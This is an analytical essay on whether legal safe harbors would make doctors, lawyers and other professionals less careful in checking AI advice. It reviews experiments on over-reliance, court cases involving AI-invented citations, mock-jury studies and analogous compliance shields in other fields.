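No published experiment appears to have given some AI users a legal safe harbor, denied it to others, and compared how carefully the two groups checked the AI's advice. Researchers have instead varied statements about who is responsible, payments for accuracy, and bonuses for working independently. These are reasonable substitutes, but each omits an important feature of the law.

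Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, come closest to testing this question. They randomly assigned licensed physicians in China to four groups and analyzed results for 96 of them. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, adapted from the national licensing exam, and rated her confidence. She then saw ChatGPT's diagnoses and could revise her own where they differed. One group read that the doctor was fully responsible for the diagnosis, and another that the doctor and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third group got reminders about responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group was told nothing about responsibility.

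| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59% | 0.15 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 60% | 0.19 |
| Shared equally with developers | 50% | 0.38 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 72% | 0.04 |

Telling doctors they were fully responsible made no detectable difference, perhaps because doctors who read no such statement assumed they were responsible anyway. If so, the comparison between full and shared responsibility is the most relevant to reducing liability. Doctors told they shared responsibility got about one more case in ten wrong than those told they were fully responsible, and their confidence was a much poorer guide to whether they were right. Critics of safe harbors could fairly cite this result. However, the difference in accuracy only just reached statistical significance, and a statement that splits responsibility differs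 from a rule that protects doctors in return for checking.

The reminders are harder to interpret. Doctors who got them revised their diagnoses about as often as doctors who shared responsibility, yet their final diagnoses were far more accurate. Liu and Wu do not report separate results for correct and incorrect AI advice, so the reminders may have helped doctors reject incorrect advice, accept correct advice, or both. Each group had only 24 doctors, and none of them faced a lawsuit. The experiment should be repeated before anyone bases a rule on this result.

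In a simulated hiring task, by contrast, reminding people of their responsibility did not make them check an AI's output more, but telling them about the system's errors did.

Financial incentives have somewhat clearer effects. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about obscure visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In their second study, with 812 people, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

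Without payment, 28% of answers were correct when people had no AI, but only 10% when they could consult it. People with access to the AI were also far more confident. Payment raised their accuracy to 17% and made them consult the AI slightly less often. They still said "I don't know" in only about 2% of answers, compared with 21% among paid participants without AI. People with the AI mostly kept deferring to it, even though on these averages they lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without it.

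In the next two studies, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, payment did make AI users decline to answer more often, raising the rate from 2% to 8% in one study and from 1% to 7% in the other. AI did not weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to admit ignorance, although Marcoccia and colleagues had expected it to. Payment and access to AI had largely separate effects, and the effect of AI was much larger.

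Other experiments also found that payment doesn't eliminate over-reliance on AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles with tempting wrong answers and secretly controlled whether the AI was right. Payment for each correct answer, combined with feedback, changed people's performance, but a faulty AI still made them less accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61% to 67% on examples that the AI got wrong, but did not reduce over-reliance among raters who had AI help.

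These results count against strong versions of both the critics' and the supporters' predictions. People rely on wrong advice even when it costs them money, so fear of liability can't be the main thing keeping them careful. But payment reduces their reliance somewhat, so removing a financial consequence would probably increase it somewhat.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why a sensible person might defer to an AI that is worse than she is. If she cares only about her reward and her effort, she accepts the AI's answer whenever

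P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the human would be right. λ is the effort the human needs to work out the answer herself, γ is the reward for a correct decision, and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose λ is 5 and γ + β is 100. She will then accept the answer of an AI up to 5 percentage points less accurate than she is. If a safe harbor reduced the penalty so that γ + β was 25, she would defer to an AI up to 20 points less accurate.

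To offset this, Holstein and colleagues tried paying people extra for correct answers they worked out themselves. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures, each shown with the AI's answer and confidence. The control group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus if they chose to solve the picture themselves and got it right. A third group could earn a 6-pence bonus, only on pictures where the AI's confidence was low.

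Both bonuses reduced the share of AI answers that people accepted without trying to solve the picture, from 51% to 13% with the flat bonus and to 20% with the targeted one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, moving from 64% to 63% with the flat bonus and to 65% with the targeted one. But on pictures where people tend to beat the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, while the flat bonus lowered it slightly.

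People with the flat bonus clicked "solve" and then entered the same answer as the AI in 45% of cases, compared with 17% in the control group. Some must have honestly reached that answer themselves, but many seem to have copied it, and several participants admitted doing so for the money. Copying was easy because the AI's answer was on the screen before participants decided whether to solve the picture. The bonus worked like a safe harbor that protects anyone who clicks a box. It rewarded the appearance of independent work and produced a lot of it, with no gain in accuracy.

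The bonuses also discouraged people from relying on the AI for pictures where it outperformed them. Acceptance of its answers on those pictures fell from 73% to 30% with the flat bonus and to 52% with the targeted one. Yet accuracy on the same pictures rose in both groups, so people who avoided the AI's button apparently still considered its advice.

More direct evidence about blame may come from *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), a registered experiment that varies how accountable people are for errors in an AI forecasting tool. It is due to end in December 2027.

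### Testing the checks themselves

A protocol could require a doctor to record her own view before she sees the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them decide first. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants disliked the ones that worked best. Hospital doctors who dislike such a protocol may look for shortcuts.

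The evidence on doctors is less clear. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Doctors diagnosed better in both arrangements than with conventional resources, so the AI was still useful after doctors had formed their own opinion. But doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer also can't protect a patient when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. In the lung pathology trial, this was by far the most common way for a wrong AI answer to become the final diagnosis, and a reminder shown only when the two disagreed would not have appeared in those cases.

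Asking doctors to think about whether to trust the AI has been less successful. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment with 20 physicians in Japan, half of whom had to judge, case by case, whether the AI's diagnoses were trustworthy. They diagnosed 42% of the cases correctly, compared with 46% for the doctors who were not asked to make this judgment. The sample is too small for the difference to mean much, but there is no sign of a benefit. The doctors' judgments about the AI were correct only 62% of the time, so requiring them to check it did not ensure that they could do so reliably.

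Requiring written reasons could plausibly make users more careful, since such reasons resemble the justifications people gave in accountability experiments, but it matters who supplies them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment in which explanations from an AI made people accept its recommendations more often, whether they were right or wrong. A protocol that had a radiologist read the program's reasons and tick a box could therefore make her less vigilant. Writing her own reasons would require at least some thought, unless she could paste in the program's.

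Planted errors work differently, by teaching users that the machine fails. In a simulated control room, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some people to rare failures of an automated aid during training. These people later checked its advice more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate the risk of following a wrong recommendation. Dratsch and colleagues did the reverse by starting with ten correct suggestions, and real AI programs do the same for months at a time.

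The AI could also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on 259 clinicians. Withholding the answers recovered part of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw inaccurate AI advice, and brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level. But clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without AI, a harm that a protocol counting only unnecessary treatment would have missed. They may have been reassured when the AI gave no answer.

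### From short tasks to professional work

Most of these experiments last less than an hour, while a safe harbor would operate for years. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies of accountability in people working with automation, and noted that nobody knew how long its effects last. The experimenter was also present in past studies, which puts some pressure on people to behave well. Wilkins told half of 40 participants that an interview would follow a computer game. No authority figure was present, but the two groups still differed in how they shared resources with an automated partner. This is encouraging, but an interview within the hour is much more immediate than a lawsuit that may never come.

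Errors are also usually far more common in experiments than in real use. In the main part of the mammogram experiment, three in ten suggestions were wrong, compared with about one in 40 readings in the lung pathology trial. People who see frequent errors have many chances to become suspicious, but a radiologist whose program is nearly always right may go weeks without a reason to doubt it. Experiments could therefore easily overstate both how vigilant she will be and how many patients would be harmed.

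Small stakes probably bias the results in the other direction. Participants risked losing 10 cents over a film question, and their professional pride didn't depend on getting the color of a uniform right. Doctors can miss a cancer, so they have stronger reasons to check the AI's advice. They also have stronger reasons to agree with it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* cites a researcher who said, in connection with studies of how people assign blame, that disagreeing with the AI and being wrong may look bad in court. The 10-cent penalty, by contrast, was the same for every wrong answer, whatever the AI recommended.

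The direction of these effects is much more likely to carry over than their size, especially for payment. Wrong advice misleads experts as well as students, and people do more of whatever the rules reward, including pretending to think. Nearly all of these experiments add accountability to people who had little of it, whereas a safe harbor would take some away from professionals who have had it throughout their careers. Larger samples wouldn't fix that difference. Those professionals might keep their habits for years, and younger doctors who trained under the safe harbor might never acquire them.

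## How AI users behave today without a safe harbor

A safe harbor can make AI users less careful only if the threat of liability is keeping them careful now. Lawyers, drivers and doctors already use AI in large numbers and remain responsible for what they do with it, so their recent conduct is the natural baseline.

### Lawyers and cases that don't exist

AI systems sometimes invent court decisions, complete with names, dates and quotations, and lawyers have filed briefs that rely on them. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires whoever signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. Part of that inquiry is very easy, because a lawyer can type a citation into a free database and see whether the case exists. An invented case in a filed brief is therefore close to proof that nobody checked, and it is clearer evidence of a lack of vigilance than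 a hospital chart.

*Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem of AI-invented citations famous. When an airline asked the court to dismiss a passenger's lawsuit, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to write their reply. The reply cited nine cases that did not exist, and the lawyers filed it without looking any of them up. They went on defending the citations after learning that the cases might be fake. In June 2023 the judge found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them $5,000.

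The lawyers' bad faith lay partly in what they did after someone noticed the problem. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, quotes later decisions in which appeals courts said that lawyers would probably have received lighter penalties if they had admitted the problem promptly. This is sensible, but it means that part of the punishment is for lying. A lawyer who plans to confess if anyone notices has less reason to check beforehand.

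Courts have been less forgiving of lawyers who say they trusted a good tool. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, a 2025 case that Rodriguez also describes, a lawyer said the fake case he cited came from the AI product of LexisNexis, a leading legal research company. The judge answered that good-faith use of a reputable tool "is no excuse," fined him, and ordered him to notify his state bar. LexisNexis had warned users to review any citation that came without a link. A safe harbor could have protected this lawyer for using an approved product, or only if he followed the warning.

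### What the count can and can't measure

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains the main database of these cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 800 involving licensed lawyers.

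Charlotin states that his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, does not track all fake citations. It includes an invented citation only if somebody notices it and a court then discusses it in a decision. Detection often depends on the opposing lawyer, who may not be checking either. The ABA Journal describes a Minneapolis court that found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up his opponent's fictional citations. Lawyers who use AI carefully don't appear in the database, and nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI, so the number of recorded cases can't show how often those briefs contain invented citations.

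Rodriguez argues from the growing number of cases that sanctions under Rule 11 have failed to deter lawyers, but this doesn't follow, because AI use was growing too. By 2025, 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work, according to a survey he cites. If the number of AI-assisted briefs rises tenfold and the number of invented citations rises only fivefold, lawyers are checking more often or the AI has improved.

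The quarterly count has recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 so far in the fourth. Some of this decline may disappear as older decisions are found, and the third-quarter figure may still rise. Vaquill found 2,184 cases in the database on October 12, and it grew by 150 in the next six weeks. Only 117 cases are from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were older decisions that Charlotin had not found before.

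Charlotin credits the decline largely to better AI. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, found uneven improvement when they gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models about 100 legal drafting tasks. GPT-5.1 invented 6.6% of its citations, significantly more than the best earlier model. But GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so newer models could still explain a decline in 2026. If Charlotin is right, we can't infer from the decline whether lawyers have become more careful.

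A drop in invented cases may hide a decline in how carefully lawyers check AI drafts. Hicks cites tests in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that a later court had set aside. A database search for the case name won't reveal a needless concession. If invented cases become rare and these errors remain, lawyers will have less reason to distrust a draft, even though they will need to read it more closely.

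### How much a careless lawyer stands to lose

The penalties are mostly small. Of 587 database entries involving US lawyers, Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 and a professional sanction in 116. The median figure was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Some of these sums cover the other side's legal fees, and some of the entries are only warnings.

Suppose a lawyer thinks one in 100 unchecked briefs would lead to a $3,000 penalty. (The odds are made up.) Skipping the check would then cost her an average of $30 per brief, about what she bills for a few minutes. A lawyer who considered only the fine would rarely check anything. Most lawyers presumably do check, so they must care more about something else, such as embarrassment in front of a judge, the risk to their license, or the wish to win.

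Garner, who writes on legal style, thinks that a lawyer who has paid a sanction is unlikely to skip citation-checking again. This is plausible for most people, but some of the lawyers whom courts catch have much larger problems. In November 2026 Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney who had been dishonest about four invented cases. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), she already owed more than $647,000 in judgments for neglecting clients' cases, incompetent work and false statements to courts. A rule about AI would probably not have made much difference to her, and cases like hers are a poor guide to how an ordinary lawyer would respond to a safe harbor.

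Rule 11 has a safe harbor, but it isn't a compliance safe harbor, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone ever checked the filing. When one side serves a motion for sanctions, the other has 21 days to withdraw the challenged filing and escape the motion. Rodriguez wants to abolish this protection for invented citations. The protection has probably had little effect so far, because judges have usually started sanctions proceedings over such citations themselves, and the 21-day period doesn't apply when they do.

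### Drivers who stop watching the road

A car with partial automation steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. She generally remains responsible for a crash, but the risk of dying in one should give her a much stronger reason to pay attention than the risk of a lawsuit.

Drivers' attention lapses even when they remain legally responsible. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed 20 volunteers over four weeks. Ten of them drove a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, as at the start. They were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The sample is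 tiny, but the change over time is informative because the drivers' legal responsibility stayed the same while they gained experience with a system that usually worked.

The institute later observed 14 people using Tesla's Autopilot, which reminds drivers to pay attention if it detects too little movement of the steering wheel. The drivers learned to respond in time to stop the reminders from escalating, and went on doing other things. The paid participants in the picture experiment similarly learned to satisfy the check by clicking "solve" and copying the AI's answer.

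Drivers lose attention during an hour of uneventful motorway even though a crash could kill them, so fear of a lawsuit won't keep a radiologist attentive through a hundred normal scans. Liability is more likely to influence decisions, such as whether to pick up a phone while driving or sign a report without opening the image.

### Whom mock jurors blame

Few courts have decided malpractice cases about AI, so researchers have asked the public to judge hypothetical ones. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 US adults. Each read about a doctor treating a patient with ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected it. In every version, the treatment harmed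 the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 repeat of the experiment with new samples in the United States and Germany. The table shows the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning less blame.

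| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 experiment, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose she gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. So these potential jurors cared more about whether she agreed with the AI than about whether she followed ordinary practice. In the 2023 US sample, both effects were much smaller, at 0.42 and 0.29 points, but agreement with the AI still mattered more. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal advantage of accepting AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The later ratings show no such growth, although the two surveys differed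 in wording and recruitment.

Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. The doctors were more lenient than the public. They considered accepting unusual advice from the AI about as reasonable as accepting standard advice, and judged a doctor most harshly for rejecting standard advice.

The ratings are averages on a reasonableness scale, so they can't be converted into a chance of losing a lawsuit. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues asked mock jurors more directly whether they would side with a patient whose brain bleed a radiologist had missed. About 56% said they would when the story mentioned no AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The share was 50% if an AI program had also missed the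 bleed, but nearly 75% if the program had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

Another group of jurors read that the program had missed the bleed and also learned its false omission rate, the share of its "nothing found" results that are wrong. Only about a third sided with the patient. Learning that this rate was low apparently made jurors more willing to forgive the radiologist for missing the bleed too.

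If she believes that jurors will react this way, then when the program marks nothing, her expected liability for an overlooked bleed is about 40% lower than it would be without AI. She therefore has less legal reason to look closely, and this happens with the kind of reliable program that is most likely to make her less attentive. When the program does flag something, overruling it puts her at much greater legal risk than missing the bleed without AI would, which encourages defensive medicine. Present law therefore encourages her to agree with the AI in both situations, even without a safe harbor.

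### Credit for looking first

A newer experiment by some of the same researchers is more encouraging about ordinary juries. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the scenario, in which an AI program flagged a brain bleed on the scan of a possible stroke patient. The radiologist missed it, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse.

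The researchers varied how the radiologist worked but kept the mistake and the patient's injury the same. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants faulted a radiologist who read the scan once, after the program had flagged it, while 53% faulted one who read it both before and after seeing the program's result. Participants were therefore giving the second radiologist credit for how they worked.

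Jurors already seem willing to reward a radiologist for forming her own view first, even though no statute requires them to. But participants in the experiment read that she had looked twice, whereas a real radiologist would need a record to prove it. The experiment also doesn't show whether her first look was careful.

All of these studies leave out much of a real lawsuit. Participants decided alone, without hearing expert witnesses argue, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. None of the studies observed doctors, so they show what a well-informed doctor should fear, but doctors' actual fears may differ.

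### Pressure to agree with the machine

Two articles from 2019 reached nearly opposite conclusions about how malpractice law would affect doctors' use of AI. Price, Gerke and Cohen, writing in the medical journal *JAMA*, argued that because the law favors customary care, a doctor who gives the usual treatment is fairly safe from liability even if the AI recommended something better, while a doctor who follows unusual advice takes a risk. They concluded that the safest way for a doctor to use AI is to confirm what she would have done anyway. On this view, the law keeps doctors skeptical of AI, but it discourages them from accepting good advice as well as bad.

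Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that once a program is clearly better than doctors at some diagnosis, the standard of care will come to require its use. A doctor who wrongly overrules the program will then have great trouble defending herself, whereas following it will be what the law expects even when the program is wrong. Doctors will learn to defer, and hospitals will see little point in paying for a second opinion that always agrees. The harm could build slowly, because doctors who stop making independent diagnoses lose the skill to catch the program's errors and stop producing the independent records that developers could use to train better programs. Froomkin and colleagues wanted the law to require meaningful human participation in the diagnosis.

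The disagreement is largely about timing, since both articles assume that a doctor is safest doing what others expect of her. The mock-jury results suggest that the change Froomkin and colleagues predicted has begun, at least among potential jurors. Price and colleagues expected a penalty for following unusual advice, but rejecting such advice did not leave a doctor better off in either US sample. Ordinary practice still matters, though. When the AI recommends the standard treatment, as it presumably does for most patients, custom and deference to the AI both favor following the recommendation, and a doctor needs unusual confidence to depart from both.

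A safe harbor that also covers documented decisions to overrule the AI would remove liability that partly penalizes users for independent judgment. That is a stronger argument for it than supporters usually make.

### Would they be worse without liability?

Some lawyers file invented cases and some drivers look at their phones despite the risk of liability, so liability isn't enough to keep everyone careful. It may still make people more careful than they would otherwise be. Finding out would require comparing how they behave now with how the same people would behave if they had less to lose.

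People who represent themselves have no law license to lose, so they offer a very rough version of that comparison. They account for 885 of the US entries in Vaquill's count, compared with 587 for lawyers. Lawyers probably file far more briefs, so their rate of invented citations is probably much lower. But that gap could exist even if sanctions deterred nobody, because lawyers also have legal training and paid research tools, while a self-represented person may not know that AI invents cases or how to look one up.

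The federal courts may already offer a better test. Rodriguez notes that appeals courts disagree about when a judge may impose Rule 11 sanctions without a party's request. Most ask whether a reasonable attorney would have filed the document. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct akin to contempt of court, and the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith. A New York lawyer who fails to check a filing but acts in good faith therefore has some protection that a Texas lawyer lacks. In *United States v. Cohen*, a New York judge imposed no sanctions over invented cases because he found no bad faith.

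Researchers could take random samples of briefs from both kinds of court, look up every citation, and compare how often lawyers cited cases that don't exist. Random sampling would avoid the database's selection problem. State bars can discipline lawyers everywhere, and many lawyers may not know which standard their court applies, so a small difference would be hard to interpret. A large difference would be the first direct evidence from working professionals that protection from liability makes AI users check less.

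## What compliance shields did in other fields

Hospitals, employers and pilots have long worked under rules that protect people who take a specified step. The rules on data encryption and workplace harassment procedures are true compliance safe harbors. Bail recommendations, an opioid guideline and surgical checklists offered no formal defense, but they gave people something to point to when a decision turned out badly. Pilots who report their own mistakes can avoid a penalty but not a lawsuit. None of these cases involved modern AI, but in each one researchers or officials learned something about what happens when a checkable step substitutes for care that others can't observe.

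### Encrypted hospital records

In the 2000s, most American states began requiring organizations to notify people whose personal data they had lost. Many of these laws made an exception for encrypted data, which nobody can read without a key. By the end of 2008, 26 states excused an organization from notifying people even if it had lost the key too. Ten others withheld the exception if someone had compromised the key.

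*Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) followed 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. In states with a blanket exemption for encrypted data, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% before the law to 52% after it. In states whose laws had no blanket exemption, it rose only from 50% to 54%. Hospitals evidently responded to the safe harbor by adopting encryption.

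About 1.9% of hospitals had a publicized data breach each year. After adjusting for size, pay and computer systems, the risk was 0.4 percentage points higher at hospitals with encryption. Hospitals with more to lose may also be more likely to encrypt, so Miller and Tucker used the legal exemptions for encryption to isolate the hospitals that encrypted because of the law. The estimated increase for those hospitals was 1.5 percentage points.

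Taken literally, that would more than double a hospital's risk, which is hard to believe of encryption software, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. Miller and Tucker suggest that the second estimate may be larger because hospitals that encrypt for a legal benefit do it less thoroughly than hospitals that want to protect their patients. If so, a safe harbor attracts users who are less committed to the precaution it requires.

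Encryption should hinder a thief, but it does little to stop a clerk with legitimate access from selling records. Insider fraud and lost equipment were more common at hospitals with encryption, but theft was not. Staff may have taken less care of laptops they thought were safe, and managers may have neglected controls on who could open which files. Miller and Tucker call this explanation speculative. Both kinds of breach were rare, and in their stricter analysis only the increase in fraud remained statistically significant.

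A hospital can comply without protecting its patients. In 2006, a thief took a laptop holding the records of 28,400 patients from a nurse's car in Detroit. The data were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer. Under a blanket exemption for encrypted data, the hospital would not have had to tell those patients about the theft.

The study counts losses but doesn't measure the harm they caused, and a lost laptop usually does less damage if its contents are unreadable. The exemptions could therefore have made hospitals more careless and still left patients better off. The data show whether a hospital used encryption but not how much of its data it encrypted. The law protected hospitals rather than individual nurses, so the study is better evidence about AI deployers than about individual users.

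Better drafting can close some of these gaps. Cook (2024) explains in *Breach Safe Harbor* that the federal exemption for health data is stricter about method. A hospital has to use acceptable algorithms and procedures, and weak encryption doesn't qualify.

### Harassment procedures as a legal defense

Dobbin and Kalev (2020) recall that harassment training and grievance procedures once looked good for both workers and employers. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in two cases that companies could use them to protect themselves from certain harassment claims. When a supervisor has harassed an employee but has not fired, demoted or similarly punished her, the employer has an affirmative defense if it can prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. In practice, employers rely heavily on having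 a grievance procedure and a training program.

This creates an awkward incentive for employers, because employees who distrust a procedure and stay silent can help the employer's defense. Such distrust is common, and for good reason. In one survey of federal workers, 66% of those who had complained of mistreatment said they had faced retaliation. Dobbin says half of all discrimination and harassment complaints lead to retaliation.

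*The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) tested whether such programs work, using data on 805 private employers from 1971 to 2002. Dobbin and Kalev tracked women's share of management jobs rather than complaints, reasoning that harassment drives women to quit. Complaints are a poor measure because training can increase them by teaching people to recognize harassment.

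After employers created a grievance procedure, Asian-American women were the only group whose share of management jobs changed significantly on average, and it fell. Results varied with how many management jobs women held. Where women held fewer than about 7%, the shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women fell, but those losses disappeared where women held more than 37.5%, and the share of Hispanic women rose.

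The results of training depended on who received it. Training for managers usually teaches them to spot harassment and step in. After it began, the share of white women in management rose by an estimated 16% in workplaces with the fewest women managers, and the shares of the three minority groups rose by 14% to 16% in workplaces with the most. Training for ordinary employees, which mostly lists forbidden behavior and punishments, had no such benefits, and the share of white women in management fell after employers introduced it. A court that asked only whether an employer had trained its staff would credit both kinds equally.

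Some evidence supports a more hopeful view of these programs. Dobbin and Kalev cite studies in which training improved people's knowledge of harassment and of how to complain. In another study, army trainees who had learned to intervene as bystanders were more likely to report doing so four months later. Women in the US armed forces who believed that their unit's leaders were making an honest effort to stop harassment reported less of it and found both training and complaint procedures more effective. Decent leaders may have less harassment in their units anyway, but it is also plausible that a procedure works better when the people running it want it to.

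Women's share of management is an indirect measure, and an employer might create a grievance procedure because harassment was already getting worse. A more basic limitation is that 95% of companies already had procedures by 1998, so the study tests the measures that courts later rewarded and can't show whether the defense itself made employers complacent. It does show that courts began accepting these programs as evidence of care before anyone had good evidence that they worked.

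### Bail judges and a recommendation to share the blame

A recommendation can change a decision by giving the decision-maker information or someone else to blame. AI usually provides both at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) describes a case in Kentucky where the information came before the chance to shift blame.

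Kentucky court officers scored arrested people from 0 to 24 on their risk of missing court or being arrested again. They could tell the judge over the phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above). In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The scoring method stayed the same. A judge could still demand money bail by giving a reason as short as "flight risk."

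About 90% of defendants qualified for the recommendation, but judges had been releasing only 32% of them without money bail. Their chance of such a release rose by about 15 percentage points, an increase of roughly half, compared with high-risk defendants, whose treatment the law did not change.

Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Before the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because officers described them as "moderate." After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The recommendation seems to account for the extra 6.2 points, a large effect given that only 16% of defendants just above the cutoff avoided money bail.

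Some of this effect could still come from the risk information, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To estimate how often they already did, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same. The label alone made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio of these figures suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%, for defendants near the cutoff where the recommendation changed.

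The law affected even cases where judges hardly needed an algorithm to see that someone was low risk. Among people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors, the rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that a judge gets blamed for releasing someone who commits a crime, but nobody can tell whether a person she kept in jail would have behaved well. After the law, Albright told McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, some of the blame for a lenient choice "may go to the legislature." A radiologist who skips a biopsy is in a similar position, because her mistake becomes visible only if the patient turns out to have cancer. Protection for following a protocol could make her more willing to skip unnecessary biopsies.

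However, nobody measured blame in Kentucky. Judges may have respected the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. They usually can't be sued over their rulings, so any protection was against bad publicity. We also can't tell from bail decisions alone whether judges thought about defendants more carefully or less.

The effect on incarceration was also much smaller than the effect on bail terms. American Constitution Society (2018) found that the release of low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only four percentage points, compared with 37 if judges had always followed the recommendation. Cover changed many decisions, but judges did not follow the recommendation automatically, and they varied widely in how often they agreed with it.

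Exposure to blame can also make people defer to algorithms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal shortly afterward. The rate of pretrial misconduct changed little. This supports advocates of safe harbors, since more scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

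### An opioid guideline that became a limit

In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a voluntary guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. It advised primary care doctors to avoid raising a patient's daily dose to the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine or more, or to "carefully justify" doing so. It did not tell doctors to cut the doses of patients already above that level, and it excluded cancer treatment and end-of-life care.

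Clinics, insurers and state governments often ignored these qualifications. Human Rights Watch's *The Story of Maria Higginbotham* describes a woman with chronic pain who had taken roughly the same doses since 2004. In March 2018 her medical provider told her that he would cut her medication by 75%, to 90 milligrams. According to Human Rights Watch (2019), he believed that she needed the medication and had done well on it, but he feared liability for prescribing high doses.

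The guideline gave doctors no legal immunity, but a doctor who stayed below 90 milligrams could cite a federal agency, while one who went above it had to defend her own judgment. Mills and Lohman report that, besides lawsuits, doctors feared drug enforcement agents, the loss of their licenses, and insurers who told them that they prescribed more than their peers. We therefore cannot tell how much of the rigidity came from liability.

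Discouraging high doses made sense because the risk of overdose rises with the dose. Prescribing had been falling since 2012, and it fell faster after the guideline appeared. But stopping a high dose may also be dangerous, even if starting it was unwise.

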